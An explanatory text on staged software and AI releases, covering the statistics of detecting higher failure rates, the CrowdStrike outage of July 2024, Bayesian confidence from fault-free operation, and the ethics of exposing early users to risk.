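A *staged release* gives a new version to a small share of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. It is also a form of sampling, since the operator uses failures seen in the first group to predict what would happen to everyone. Choosing the group at random makes the prediction more reliable, because people who volunteer for new versions may use them differently from other users.

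A small rise in the failure rate is hard to detect. Suppose the old version fails on 0.10 per cent of uses and the new one on 0.12 per cent, and the operator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5 per cent test. The standard formula for the number of uses needed in each group is:

**uses per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance test, and 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The answer is about 430,000 uses. Detecting a rise to 0.2 per cent takes about 23,500 uses per group, and detecting a rise to 1 per cent takes about 1,100.

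A service with 10 million uses a day could collect 430,000 uses from 1 per cent of its traffic in just over four days, if it can recognise failures automatically. If people had to judge every output at 1,000 a day, judging two groups of that size would take more than two years. Running the test every day and stopping at the first significant result would also raise the chance of a false alarm, from 5 per cent with one test to about 19 per cent with ten.

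The harm from a faulty version depends on how many people use it, how much worse it is, and how long it stays in service:

**extra failures = uses per day × rise in failure rate × (days to detect + days to roll back)**

Suppose a new version doubles the failure rate to 0.2 per cent, and engineers need 12 hours after detecting the rise to confirm the cause and restore the old version:

| Share of traffic | Time to collect 23,500 uses | Extra failures before detection | Extra failures during the 12 hours |
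|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 hours | 24 | 50 |
| 10% | 34 minutes | 24 | 500 |
| 100% | 3 minutes | 24 | 5,000 |

Each row has the same number of extra failures before detection because the operator needs the same amount of evidence. A small first stage helps by reducing failures during the 12 hours when the fault is known but the faulty version is still running. It also reduces failures during delays in noticing the fault, such as a weekend when nobody is looking at the results.

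Faster rollback helps at every stage. Operators can prepare for it by keeping the old version running alongside the new one and checking that the old version can still read any data the new one has saved. OpenAI needed about a day to return ChatGPT users to the earlier GPT-4o. Rollback doesn't undo what the faulty version did, so a shop that had issued double refunds would still have to recover the money.

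Human reviewers can fall behind as a release grows. Rao and colleagues say that one of the main barriers to monitoring AI is the difficulty of expanding human monitoring alongside rapid releases. An operator can delay the next stage until reviewers have caught up with the current one.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software for business computers and often sends it files with rules for recognising new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

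CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch the company introduced in February. A new type of rule had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. CrowdStrike's tests and its first few live updates had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the software never checked for the missing value. One rule in the July update required a specific value in that field, so the software tried to read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

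A separate program had checked the new rules before release, but it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. The earlier updates had worked without trouble for months, but they provided no evidence about a rule that used the last field.

CrowdStrike sent the file to customers without a staged release and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed computers could not start properly to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. About 99 per cent of the usual number of machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

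If one in 1,000 of these computers had received the file first, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A few hundred crashes would have revealed the problem within minutes. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, with a waiting period between stages, and lets customers choose when to receive them. Delaying the files is risky because they protect against attacks that may already be under way, but an hour's delay to try this one on a small first group would have been worth the risk.

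A staged release was well suited to catching this fault because the failures were frequent, immediate and obvious. An AI system that gives wrong tax deadlines slightly more often could pass through every stage without anyone noticing.

### Gaining confidence from early use

Once a small release has gone well, the operator has to decide how quickly to expand it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, offer a way to calculate this for driverless vehicles. They start with the probability, *P*, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. *P* is based on evidence gathered before release, such as how engineers built and checked the system.

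Suppose the system then completes a number of trips without a mishap, and the operator wants to know the chance of completing *k* times as many more. If the system does have a fault, let *x* be the probability that it would have got through the trips so far. By Bayes' theorem:

**probability of no mishap = (P + (1 − P) × xᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P) × x)**

Nobody knows *x*, so Bishop and colleagues use the value that gives the lowest chance of no mishap. As in Bishop and Bloomfield's limit, the worst case is a fault that is neither very frequent nor very rare. With *P* at 90 per cent and *k* at 5, the worst *x* is about 0.7, and the chance of no mishap is at least 94 per cent.

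The operator needs to start with *P* at about 92 per cent to have 95 per cent confidence in five times as many trips. It could then run a fleet of fixed size for two months and be confident about the next ten. But a growing fleet completes those trips sooner. In one example, the operator runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the period covered by its confidence from ten years to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps that period above 15 months.

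The same method might apply to a rare, severe mishap by an AI agent, such as deleting a customer's database. If the company starts out 92 per cent sure that its permission system makes this impossible, then after 10,000 tasks without a deletion it can be 95 per cent confident that the next 50,000 will also be free of one. That covers 50 days at 1,000 tasks a day, but only five days at 10,000.

Bishop and colleagues say that the method requires the system and its conditions of use to stay the same, and that a single mishap destroys all the confidence gained. They consider it suitable for simple vehicles in places such as mines, but for cars meant for public roads, only in the early stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that carries over evidence from an earlier version if there is reason to think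 the new version is an improvement. AI companies often lack such a reason, since retraining can make some behaviour better and some worse.

### Users as test subjects and harm that can't be undone

Staged release makes the first users test subjects, often without their knowledge. With driverless cars, it also endangers pedestrians who never chose to take part. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, argued in his 2022 talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* that using testing without mishaps so far to justify more testing exposes road users to undue risk. He said phased releases of software updates have the same problem.

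Testing can't find every fault, so somebody will always be the first to meet the ones that remain. Releasing a system to everyone at once makes every user a test subject. Releasing it to a small group first reduces the number of people harmed, but it is still unfair to expose that group to a danger the company could have found beforehand.

Releasing to a small group first also gives little protection against rare catastrophes, which a simulation before release will probably miss too. If a service has 10 million uses a day and the new version handles 1 per cent of them, a fault that causes a catastrophe once in every 10 million uses has only about a 7 per cent chance of showing up within a week. Harm that takes months to appear can also go unnoticed until after the last stage.

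Operators can make more actions reversible. A shop can hold refunds for a day before paying them, and an agent can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. If reviewers find a fault in time, they can undo its effects as well as restore the old version. This makes the service slower, and some actions can't be made reversible. An operator can't make a leaked medical record private again, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the downloaded copies.

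Where harm would be severe and permanent, developers need evidence that a system is safe before they expose anyone to it. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose that developers first use analysis, simulation and testing to build a case that a car will meet its safety target, then use data from the road to increase confidence in that case. They recognise that considerable uncertainty will remain at release, and that repeating full-scale road tests before every software update would probably cost too much.

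Approval in advance can also be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Regulators approved the aircraft in 2017, and two crashes within five months of each other killed 346 people. Airlines kept flying it after the first crash, and regulators grounded it worldwide only after the second.
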